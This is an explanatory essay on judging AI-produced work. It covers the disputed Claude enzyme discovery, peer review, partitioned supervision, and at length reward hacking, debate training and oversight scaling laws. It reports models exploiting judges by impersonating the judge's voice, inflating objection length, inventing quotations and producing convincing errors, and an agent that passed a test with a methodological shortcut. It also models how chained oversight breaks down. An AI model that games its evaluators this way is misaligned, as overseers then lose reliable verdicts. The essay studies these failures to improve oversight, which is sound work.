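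According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked out 20 enzyme genes for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) and the other for a protein of unknown function. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* adds that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system.

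Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying these systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had not published the findings but had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

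The announcement and the dispute involve several claims, and an outsider would need something different to judge each one:

| Claim | What an outsider would need | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats lie next to the enzyme's gene | The DNA sequences and the skill to search them | Biologists who work with such databases |
| Nobody had published a description of the system | A thorough search of papers and patents | Anyone with time and some training |
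| Nobody knew about the system | Unpublished drafts and talk among specialists | Mestre's group and its colleagues |
| Claude found it without Mestre's work | The prompts, the agents' logs and a record of the training data | Anthropic |
| The system can edit genes | Further laboratory experiments | Nobody yet |

Anthropic and Mestre may both be right about novelty, because Anthropic was referring to published work and Mestre to what people knew. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. An excellent biologist who had never heard those conversations would have called the system new, and so would a model that searched the literature. No literature search could have found Mestre's unpublished drafts, whereas a better search would have shown OpenAI researchers that the Erdős problems they thought were open already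 had published solutions.

It is harder to judge whether Claude's agents drew on Mestre's work. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes an email to CNN in which he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". But two groups that describe the same genes in the same viruses will produce similar descriptions even if neither has seen the other's. Both groups also reanalysed data from the same 2022 experiment on an infected microbe. This is stronger evidence that the agents drew on his work, but if only a few suitable experiments exist, independent researchers would often pick the same one. Hindustan Times reports that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes coincidence somewhat more plausible.

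According to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), Mestre added in October that Claude had been able to read parts of his group's Google Drive and Slack messages, but that he could not tell whether any of this had guided the result. He still objected to the word "autonomous", because the prompt had set a narrow problem and experts had already prepared the data. Anthropic had not published the exact prompts, so outsiders could not assess that objection either. Asking Claude would hardly help, since a model has no reliable record of which documents shaped an answer.

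An evaluator who lacks unpublished information can sometimes ask the people who hold it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two cases in which agents worked on researchers' unpublished questions. Those researchers judged the agents' results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and researchers may prefer their own way of answering a question. But unlike an outside reviewer, they had already worked on the problems.

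### What journals' past choices reveal

Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers for a journal or conference, depends heavily on unwritten requirements. An experienced editor often knows what a journal wants without being able to list it. A model may be able to learn these requirements from the pattern in thousands of editorial decisions, although it could not recover a single forgotten decision that left no record.

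Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested this in eight fields. They took articles published after June 2025 and reduced each to a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. Experts had sorted the journals into four tiers by standing. The task was to identify the journal's tier from the pitch alone. Each tier supplied a quarter of the pitches, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

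Leading general-purpose models averaged about 32%. The researchers then trained small models on roughly 2,100 to 5,600 other pitches per field, labelled by tier. The best trained model scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. GPT-5.5 did no better when it reasoned at length before answering, which fits the idea that general models lacked information about what these fields select and couldn't work it out by reasoning longer.

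In management, the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The editors' majority vote matched the tier 41.6% of the time, excluding ties, while the best trained model scored 59.2%. The comparison favours the model because it was trained on 4,479 examples labelled with the correct tier, whereas the editors relied on experience. Each pitch was rated by only about three editors, who normally see a whole paper. With 120 pitches, the model's score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

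The answer key records where an article appeared, which Gong and colleagues treat as a proxy for how the field judges an idea, not for its true quality. An editor who rates a brilliant idea highly is marked wrong if the article appeared in a low-tier journal. If a field's journals have undervalued some kind of work for decades, a model trained on their choices will undervalue it too. The pitches also leave out methods and results, so a high score doesn't mean an article's findings are true.

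The transport manager could use a model like this, trained on the city's past decisions about bridges. It might predict quite well what the deputy engineer would say. The small models in the experiment were more confident when they were right, so she could refer the cases where the model was unsure. But the model would have learned from cases in which the drawings were mostly correct, and nothing in this assessment would show that it was an exception. Also, even if the model confidently predicted that the deputy engineer would approve, the deputy engineer would not actually have done so.

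### Language models in the hands of reviewers

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied assisted evaluation at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference that received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. The conference used two review policies, which the researchers assigned at random for some of the papers and reviewers. One policy banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and its background and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or suggest its strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers could upload papers only to tools that don't train on what users enter, which guarded against what Mestre feared had happened to his drafts.

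The choice of policy made almost no difference to the verdicts. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviewers were about equally confident under both. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior reviewers who oversaw them rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The extra length explained part of the difference in ratings.

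In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. The experiment therefore compares two policies, not reviewing with and without a model. If the survey figures held for the randomised reviewers, the permissive policy raised use by 69 percentage points, and the effect of using a model would be about one and a half times the measured effect (1/0.69). The effect on acceptance would still be under one percentage point.

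These results are mildly reassuring about stability, since changing the available assistance did not shift the verdicts on average. They can't show whether the same papers would have been accepted, because two policies could each accept 27% of papers and agree on only some of them. They also can't show whether the verdicts were right, which would require a standard outside the review process. Unaided reviewers are not a safe standard either, since in an earlier experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper.

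### Grading reviews without the paper

Conferences want to know which reviews are good, and a language model can grade thousands of them cheaply. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 3,563 reviews on features such as specific evidence, explicit reasoning and falsifiable claims. The model saw the reviews but not the papers they assessed.

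Reviews by an AI system averaged 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, while recent human reviews averaged 2.86. The AI reviews were longer, and adjusting statistically for length and conference removed 74% of the gap. The comparison included only 101 AI reviews, which covered different papers from the human ones and came from a public showcase that may have displayed the system's better work.

Even a fair comparison of this kind could not show whether the reviewers were right. Suppose a reviewer objects that the second experiment had only twelve participants, too few to support the paper's main conclusion. The objection is specific and anyone with the paper can check it, so it gets a good grade, even if the experiment actually had 1,200 participants. Chen and colleagues conclude that such scores measure how well a review articulates an analysis but do not establish that the reviewer carried one out.

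Other results suggest that the grades measure a general style. The nine features largely rose and fell together, as if the grader had formed one overall impression. Reviews of papers that the conferences had selected for special presentation did not get higher grades. When an older version of Claude labelled 85 of the reviews by their style of reasoning, it agreed with the newer version on only a third of them, so the grades were unstable when the judge changed.

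One small test had a more favourable result. A model wrote two reviews of each of 35 papers, similar in length and detail, with one built around a serious concern and the other around trivial requests. The grader, also a model, preferred the review with the serious concern for 33 of the 35 papers. But models from the same family wrote and graded the reviews, and nobody established that the serious concerns were correct.

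### Specialists who can only say "not this one"

In Gong and colleagues' work, one model learned a pattern from many people's decisions. Sometimes the knowledge stays divided among specialists, and none of them can give the right answer. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such exclusions alone.

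Suppose each question has K possible answers, only one of them correct, and a specialist for each answer. The model answers correctly with unknown probability A. For each question, a specialist rules out one wrong answer, chosen uniformly at random from the K − 1 wrong ones. The experimenter measures the rate r at which the model has picked the answer that was ruled out.

When the model is right, it never picks the excluded answer, because that answer is always wrong. When the model is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the chance that the specialist excluded that same one is 1/(K − 1). So

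r = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

With four options and a rate of 5%, we can calculate the model's accuracy as 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%, without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

Exclusions give a less precise estimate, because any error in r is multiplied by K − 1. With a thousand complete labels, the experimenter could estimate an accuracy of 85% to within about 2.2 points either way. With a thousand exclusions, the margin would be about 4.1 points. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n complete labels takes (1 + (K − 2)/A)n exclusions, which is about 3,350 for every thousand labels in this example and would be about 10,400 with ten options.

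The formula depends on every wrong answer having the same chance of being excluded. Yin and colleagues ensure this by sending each question to a specialist chosen at random, who says whether the correct answer is the one in their own field. If it is, the experimenter gains a complete label; otherwise, the specialist has ruled out one wrong answer.

Hospitals don't normally work this way, since they send patients to whichever specialist seems most relevant. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 85% and its errors are always the most tempting wrong diagnosis. If the specialists mostly rule out far-fetched diagnoses and exclude the tempting one in only 10% of the cases the model gets wrong, r is 1.5% and the formula gives an accuracy of 95.5%. If they exclude it in 60% of those cases, r is 9% and the formula gives 73%.

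Specialists' mistakes also distort the result. Suppose cases with four options are assigned at random, and each specialist wrongly rejects one in ten of the cases that belong to their field. Some right answers then count as excluded, and the estimate for the same model falls from 85% to about 77%.

The method also needs a fixed list of answers that covers the whole problem, and a bridge assessment has no such list. A corrosion engineer may find no fault when relying on the traffic forecast, and a traffic planner may find none when relying on the stated strength of the girders. If both figures are out of date, the assessment is unsound even though each specialist has correctly reported that the fault is not in their own field.

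### Approving the rules instead of each change

Gholinejad proposes that people stop trying to judge every piece of an AI system's work. In software, they would approve the project's decisions and its contracts, which set out what each part of a program must provide to the others. Automatic checks would then compare every code change with these records. The records are short, rarely revised and far fewer than the code changes, so people could still read them when agents write code faster than anyone can review it.

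A simple model illustrates the problem this is meant to solve. Suppose, as before, that about 23% of changes rest on at least one outdated fact, and that a reviewer who reads such a change notices the problem 80% of the time. If 100 changes are made each week and a team can review them all, it catches about 18 of the 23 that rest on outdated facts. If agents now produce 1,000 changes a week, about 226 rest on outdated facts, but the team still reads only 100 changes and catches 18, so the share it catches falls from 80% to 8%. An automatic check that covered every change and caught 90% of those resting on outdated facts would miss about 23.

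Those rates are only illustrative, and Gholinejad reports no measured effect of the proposed system, OSTEON. Gholinejad also acknowledges that a check can't detect an outdated record if nobody has flagged it, so a change that agrees with that record will pass. The division of labour resembles that of a Lean proof, but a change to a program can agree with every recorded decision and still be wrong. An AI agent also does part of the checking in OSTEON, so somebody has to evaluate that agent.

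For the bridge, the city might approve a maximum load, an acceptable level of risk and a list of inspections that must be recent. The manager could check an assessment against these criteria herself. The acceptable risk would also be chosen by people entitled to choose it, rather than by whoever reads the assessment.

### Time, authority and a fruit fly

Somebody still has to notice when work satisfies the rules but not their purpose. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example from a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It passed the automatic test because its final figures fell within the permitted range.

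When the researchers reviewed its steps, they found that it had measured one fly and used it to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. The laboratory normally calculated a figure for each fly and then averaged them, which preserves the differences between flies. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

An outsider could have found the shortcut in the agent's records, but only with time and some idea of what to look for. Such records are long. In another example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages (7,230 words) to answer one geography question. The outsider would also have needed to know that using one fly was a fault rather than a sensible saving. Passi and Singh therefore argue that organisations should give overseers time, training, authority and knowledge of the field, and should decide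 in advance who may stop an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result.

Their evidence comes largely from close observation of one laboratory. It shows convincingly how a scientist's knowledge exposed an error that a test had missed, but it doesn't measure how much more overseers would catch with more time or training. Their argument about authority depends less on such measurements, because even an overseer who fully understands a fault can't prevent the harm if she has no power to stop the work.

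The transport manager may still get the blame. If she signs on Friday and the bridge later fails, her name will be on the assessment, although the drawings she relied on were wrong and the decision was not hers to make. She is close to being a "moral crumple zone", a term Passi and Singh borrow for a person who takes the blame for failures that others helped cause.

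## What happens when models grow stronger and train on the verdicts

When the transport manager signs an assessment, she approves only that one. If a developer trains the next model on thousands of verdicts like hers, each approval also makes similar assessments more common. A judge who is right about most of the work she sees can therefore still be a poor source of reward, because training on her verdicts changes the work she will see next.

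### Selecting whatever the judge accepts

Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, 45% are plainly wrong and 5% are convincingly wrong. The judge accepts 80% of the right ones, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the convincingly wrong ones, so about 81% of her verdicts are correct. In each round of training, the developer keeps only the outputs she accepts, and the next model produces the three kinds in the proportions that remain. After n rounds, right, plainly wrong and convincingly wrong outputs are in the ratio

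0.5 × 0.8ⁿ : 0.45 × 0.1ⁿ : 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ.

| Rounds of training | Right | Plainly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Outputs the judge accepts | Wrong outputs the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 49% | 82% |
| 1 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 75% | 46% |
| 2 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 81% | 13% |
| 5 | 81% | 0% | 19% | 83% | 5% |
| 10 | 64% | 0% | 36% | 85% | 5% |
| 14 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 88% | 5% |

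The first two rounds help a lot because they remove nearly all the plain errors. After that, the share of correct outputs falls, and by round 14 it is below half. The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the model was steadily improving.

The judge treats each kind of output in round 14 exactly as she did at the start. But q, the share of wrong outputs she rejects, drops from 82% to 13% in two rounds, because the wrong outputs she could recognise have almost disappeared. By then she accepts 87% of wrong outputs and only 80% of right ones, so her acceptance is weak evidence that an output is wrong, and further training on it does harm.

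Because q falls before accuracy does, a developer with expert labels would get an early warning. After the first round, about 270 randomly chosen outputs would contain some 50 errors, enough to tell a q of 46% from one of 82%. This warning would be unavailable in a field without experts, because nobody could compute q there.

Starting with fewer convincing errors helps little. If they made up 0.5% of the original outputs instead of 5%, with plain errors making up the difference, the share of right outputs would still drop below half, in round 27. It matters more whether the judge accepts convincing errors more often than right answers. If she accepted 75% of convincing errors, the share of right outputs would keep rising towards 100%.

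The illustration leaves out a lot. Real training adjusts a model's weights instead of sorting a fixed stock of outputs, and developers often penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which slows the drift. A model can also learn the subject and correctly answer questions it used to get wrong, or it can discover convincing errors that it never made at the start. The developer could also replace the judge or warn her about the errors.

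Researchers call the general problem reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting faults in how the reward is measured. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. For example, a model's confident description of its program may sway a judge who reads it, but it doesn't change the result of running the program on test cases.

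### Selection without training

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment measured this kind of selection directly. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematics. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored each solution on how likely it was to be right. The researchers then calculated the effect of drawing n solutions at random and keeping the highest-scoring one.

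This procedure is called best-of-n. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the probability of picking the solution ranked r is (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. The top solution out of 50 has a 2% chance of being picked when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. A larger n selects more strongly for solutions the judge scores highly, much as more training would, and takes far less compute to test.

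Whether the judge was a useful source of reward depended on the task. On the programming problems, stronger selection produced solutions that the judge rated higher but that were correct less often. On the grid puzzles, stronger selection with the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Adding a critic prevented the decline under selection in programming, because the judge accepted fewer solutions and the selected ones were right more often. Giving Sonnet extra thinking time instead did not prevent it. Having Sonnet answer the critic in a further round helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy in formal mathematics. Selecting the critic's most effective objections made no detectable difference to accuracy, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small effect, and the questions may have been too easy to need a stronger critic.

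Evidence of drift with human judges dates back to 2024, when Wen and colleagues published *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* summarizes their paper as showing that training on human feedback can reward answers that are convincing but factually flawed.

### Whether a critic improves the labels

If a critic can make a judge reject convincing errors more often, training on the judge's verdicts should be safer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether a critic has this effect. It treated the verdicts as reward labels but did not train a model on them. The judge saw either an answer alone, an answer with the proposer's defence, or an answer with arguments from both the proposer and a critic.

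Debate helped in three pairings of models, all with a critic better than the judge at checking solutions. In those pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than when it heard only the proposer. The proposer's defence alone made judges more willing to accept answers, right or wrong.

On the programming problems, the researchers tested whether debate's gain came merely from reading more text by replacing the critic with a second, independent adviser that defended its own answer. Debate still did better. However, the wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference. In one pairing, simpler instructions cut debate's advantage from 14 points to 7, mainly because judges without a critic did better with them.

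A gain of this size can delay drift without preventing it. In the illustration, if a critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for convincing errors from 95% to 85%, the share of right answers would fall below half in round 38 instead of round 14. The decline would stop only if the judge accepted convincing errors no more often than right answers.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added a mathematics task and described success as requiring a minimum level of ability in the judge. If such a threshold exists, better critics could keep helping a judge above it, but a judge below it could not use the critics' findings. Nobody has established whether a person judging work outside her field would meet it.

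### Training with an opponent

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear success in training models to debate. A year earlier, another team's trained debaters had failed to make judges significantly more accurate. In the 2024 study, the judge answered reading questions without access to the text, and the debaters argued for assigned answers. The result showed that training can make debaters more useful to a judge, but it did not show that a model rewarded by such a judge will give better answers of its own.

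*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested this second question in August 2026. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model replaces human raters. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, and the trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

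In the debate runs, the same model wrote solutions as the solver and short objections to them as the critic. The judge read a solution and its objection, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six of the votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. In the ordinary runs, the judge read only the solution. For comparison, a further run based the reward on the correct answers. The other runs used those answers only to measure the results.

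Without a critic, accuracy rose at first, soon peaked and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising, according to the team's summary. This was much like the selection illustration. The solver had learned to write remarks in its solutions as if it were the judge or a critic. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the solver's steps.

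With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with correct answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on the judge, about 45%. The researchers consider the stability more important than the 2.1-point gain, and they seem right. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that declines soon after its peak is of little use.

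They measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for uninformative ones. This correlation, ρ, also limits how many expert labels a judge can save. The correlation can fall just because the model improves. If the evaluator always accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the correlation is 0.34 when the model is right 75% of the time and 0.20 when it is right 95% of the time. But without a critic, the correlation kept falling even while the model got worse, so the model's improvement can't explain the whole decline.

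Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers trained the debate runs at a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. However, both roles seem to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through, and accuracy did not then collapse. The two-point gain comes from only four debate runs and three ordinary ones. The researchers also acknowledge that they treated several answers to the same problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

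### What the critic learned

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By late in training it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections were to steps the solver had really skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex.

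In early trials with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers restored the balance by limiting objections to between 50 and 150 words. They think models trained to debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something like this restrains them. However, the critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

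The judge's ability also mattered. The researchers weakened it by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. The solver then exploited it sooner, and the critic began to invent quotations and write in capitals. When the solver was allowed to reply to the critic, accuracy recovered almost to the level reached with the normal judge and one objection. The replies also used capitals and accusations, but the judge returned to discussing the mathematics.

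In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. The researchers call this a mild test, and a model that had learned to mislead through earlier training might behave differently.

They also tried two simpler remedies. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than in the ordinary runs. Having the solver write short numbered steps, so the judge could check each one separately, produced a lower peak and then a rapid decline. Dividing work into small pieces evidently doesn't help by itself. It helps in the debate theorem because an opponent directs the judge to a false piece.

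The prover–estimator game, a more elaborate version of that idea, has had difficulties too. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play it on long texts with verifiable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory's assumptions but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### More accurate answers and less accurate verdicts

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 but got a different outcome. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses it alongside its own experiment. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The model's answers became more accurate during training. They ended up more accurate with debate than with a lone adviser, but less accurate than when the model was rewarded for matching the correct answers.

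The judge's verdicts became much less accurate, however. In the longer version of the debate, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language. Sometimes it agreed that a solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The selection illustration suggests how a model can learn more mathematics from worse verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks then lower these figures to 30% and 5%. If 80% of solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 43%. But a right solution was four times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward, and is now six times as likely, so the reward favors right solutions more strongly than before.

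The verdicts in this example could still train a model, but nobody should use them to decide whether to open a bridge. Wells and colleagues therefore distinguish the quality of the solver's answers from that of the judge's verdicts. The answers may be all that matters to a developer who plans to use the trained model without a critic or judge, but the transport manager needs the verdict.

The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain their results. Wells and colleagues did not impose the strict limit on how much the critic could write, and their critic always had the last word. Their model could already solve most of the problems, so they restricted its reasoning to leave room for improvement. They showed results for a single random seed and warned against drawing strong conclusions from them. But both teams found that the critic would exploit the judge if the rules allowed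 it.

### Oversight as a game between unequal players

All of these experiments use a particular pair of models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and overseen grows. They described oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to detect misconduct or error, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard.

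They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the Guard has rating E_G and the Houdini has rating E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

Each model has separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini, because a model may be better at one role than the other. Engels and colleagues compare these ratings with the model's general ability, which they measure by its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard. They expect skill in a role to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise linearly with general ability, and level off once no better play is possible. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players will always draw, however intelligent they are.

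In the debate game, two debaters (the Houdinis) argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) picked one. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, were no better at defeating a judge. One would expect this if a stronger model argues both the true and the false side better.

The result suggests that a judge might not do worse merely because the debaters improve. It is less reassuring for human judges, since the gains came from using a more capable judge and people do not improve with each new generation of models. The debaters had also only been instructed to win, not trained on the judge's verdicts. Training on verdicts is what led the solver in the mathematics experiment to impersonate its judge.

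A developer might try to cross a large gap in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a head start of a points over a Houdini of equal ability. If the final model is g points stronger than the first Guard and the chain has n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

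(1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))⁻ⁿ.

With a gap of 800 points and a head start of 400 for the Guard, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, two steps 25%, and four steps 33%. Eight steps succeed only 27% of the time, because the additional chances to fail outweigh the greater safety of each step. If the Guard has no head start, one step is best, but it succeeds only 1% of the time.

Engels and colleagues used the ratings they had measured to estimate the best achievable success rate for a 400-point gap in four games. The rate for debate was 51.7%, which represents almost no oversight because a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time. The rates for the other three games, in which a random Guard would almost never win, were between 9.4% and 13.5%. In one of these games, the Guard had to find a hidden flaw in a program. More capable models produced working flaws more often, but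 their working flaws were no harder to detect.

These percentages are rough extrapolations. The models dated from early 2025 or earlier, and the strongest was only 274 points above the weakest on the leaderboard, so nobody had observed a 400-point gap. The formula also treats the steps as independent. If one overseer wrongly approves its successor, the untrustworthy model becomes the Guard for the next step, and the later steps no longer offer the protection the formula assumes.

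The training results suggest another way a chain could fail. If a model learns to exploit its judge and the developer then makes it the next judge, it may reward the same tricks. The formula doesn't account for this because it represents a Guard's skill by general ability alone.

### Whether more expertise would stop the drift

Much of the drift in the training experiments had little to do with mathematics. Long objections, capital letters and remarks written in the judge's voice can sway a judge on any subject. Even a judge who knows enough mathematics to solve a problem might give them too much weight.

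Wells and colleagues found support for this when they repeated their experiment with the debaters' own starting model as the judge. At first, this judge classified solutions almost perfectly. It too came to reject more and more correct solutions, though its ability made this happen later and to a lesser extent than with the small judge.

When the Google DeepMind team trained on only a fifth of its problems, learning to satisfy the judge carried over to new problems better than learning from correct answers did. The researchers suggest that a model may be able to exploit the same weakness in a judge on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a model may learn a general trick long before it learns to produce a separate convincing error for each problem.

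This team's critic was the debater mentioned earlier that learned only slowly to convince a judge of the truth. When the researchers instead rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so fairly well. The judge therefore had access to the necessary knowledge but often failed to use it. The researchers don't know whether the judge's votes were too erratic for the critic to learn from or the judge changed its verdicts too rarely.

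The weakened judge is the main evidence that missing expertise causes drift, because it was less able to solve the problems and drifted sooner. But the researchers had removed most of its reasoning, so it was also less able to examine what it read. To separate the two effects, a better test would give one judge specialist notes on each problem, leave an otherwise identical judge without them, and train a separate model against each. If both judges drifted equally, missing expertise would not be the main cause.

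The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can limit the length of objections, delete remarks addressed to the judge and remove bold type without knowing any mathematics or engineering. None of this would help with a corrosion figure that is too low, which could appear in an assessment that is short, polite and free of tricks. If developers trained a model on the verdicts of many transport managers, an assessment with that figure would earn as much reward as a sound one. It might earn more if the low figure made the conclusion simpler and the managers liked simple conclusions.

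Competition mathematics probably understates this second problem. The judge could solve most of the maths problems itself, each had a definite answer, and a critic could often point to a particular line. The task was harder than ordinary review in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right even when it found a flaw in the reasoning. But the researchers expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on questions of judgement.

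The researchers could also compare the judge's verdicts with correct answers while they developed the method. A developer without such answers would still have noticed a critic that won nearly every debate, and could have limited the length of its arguments. But a slow rise in convincingly wrong solutions would have been much harder to notice, because the judge's reward would have looked like progress.
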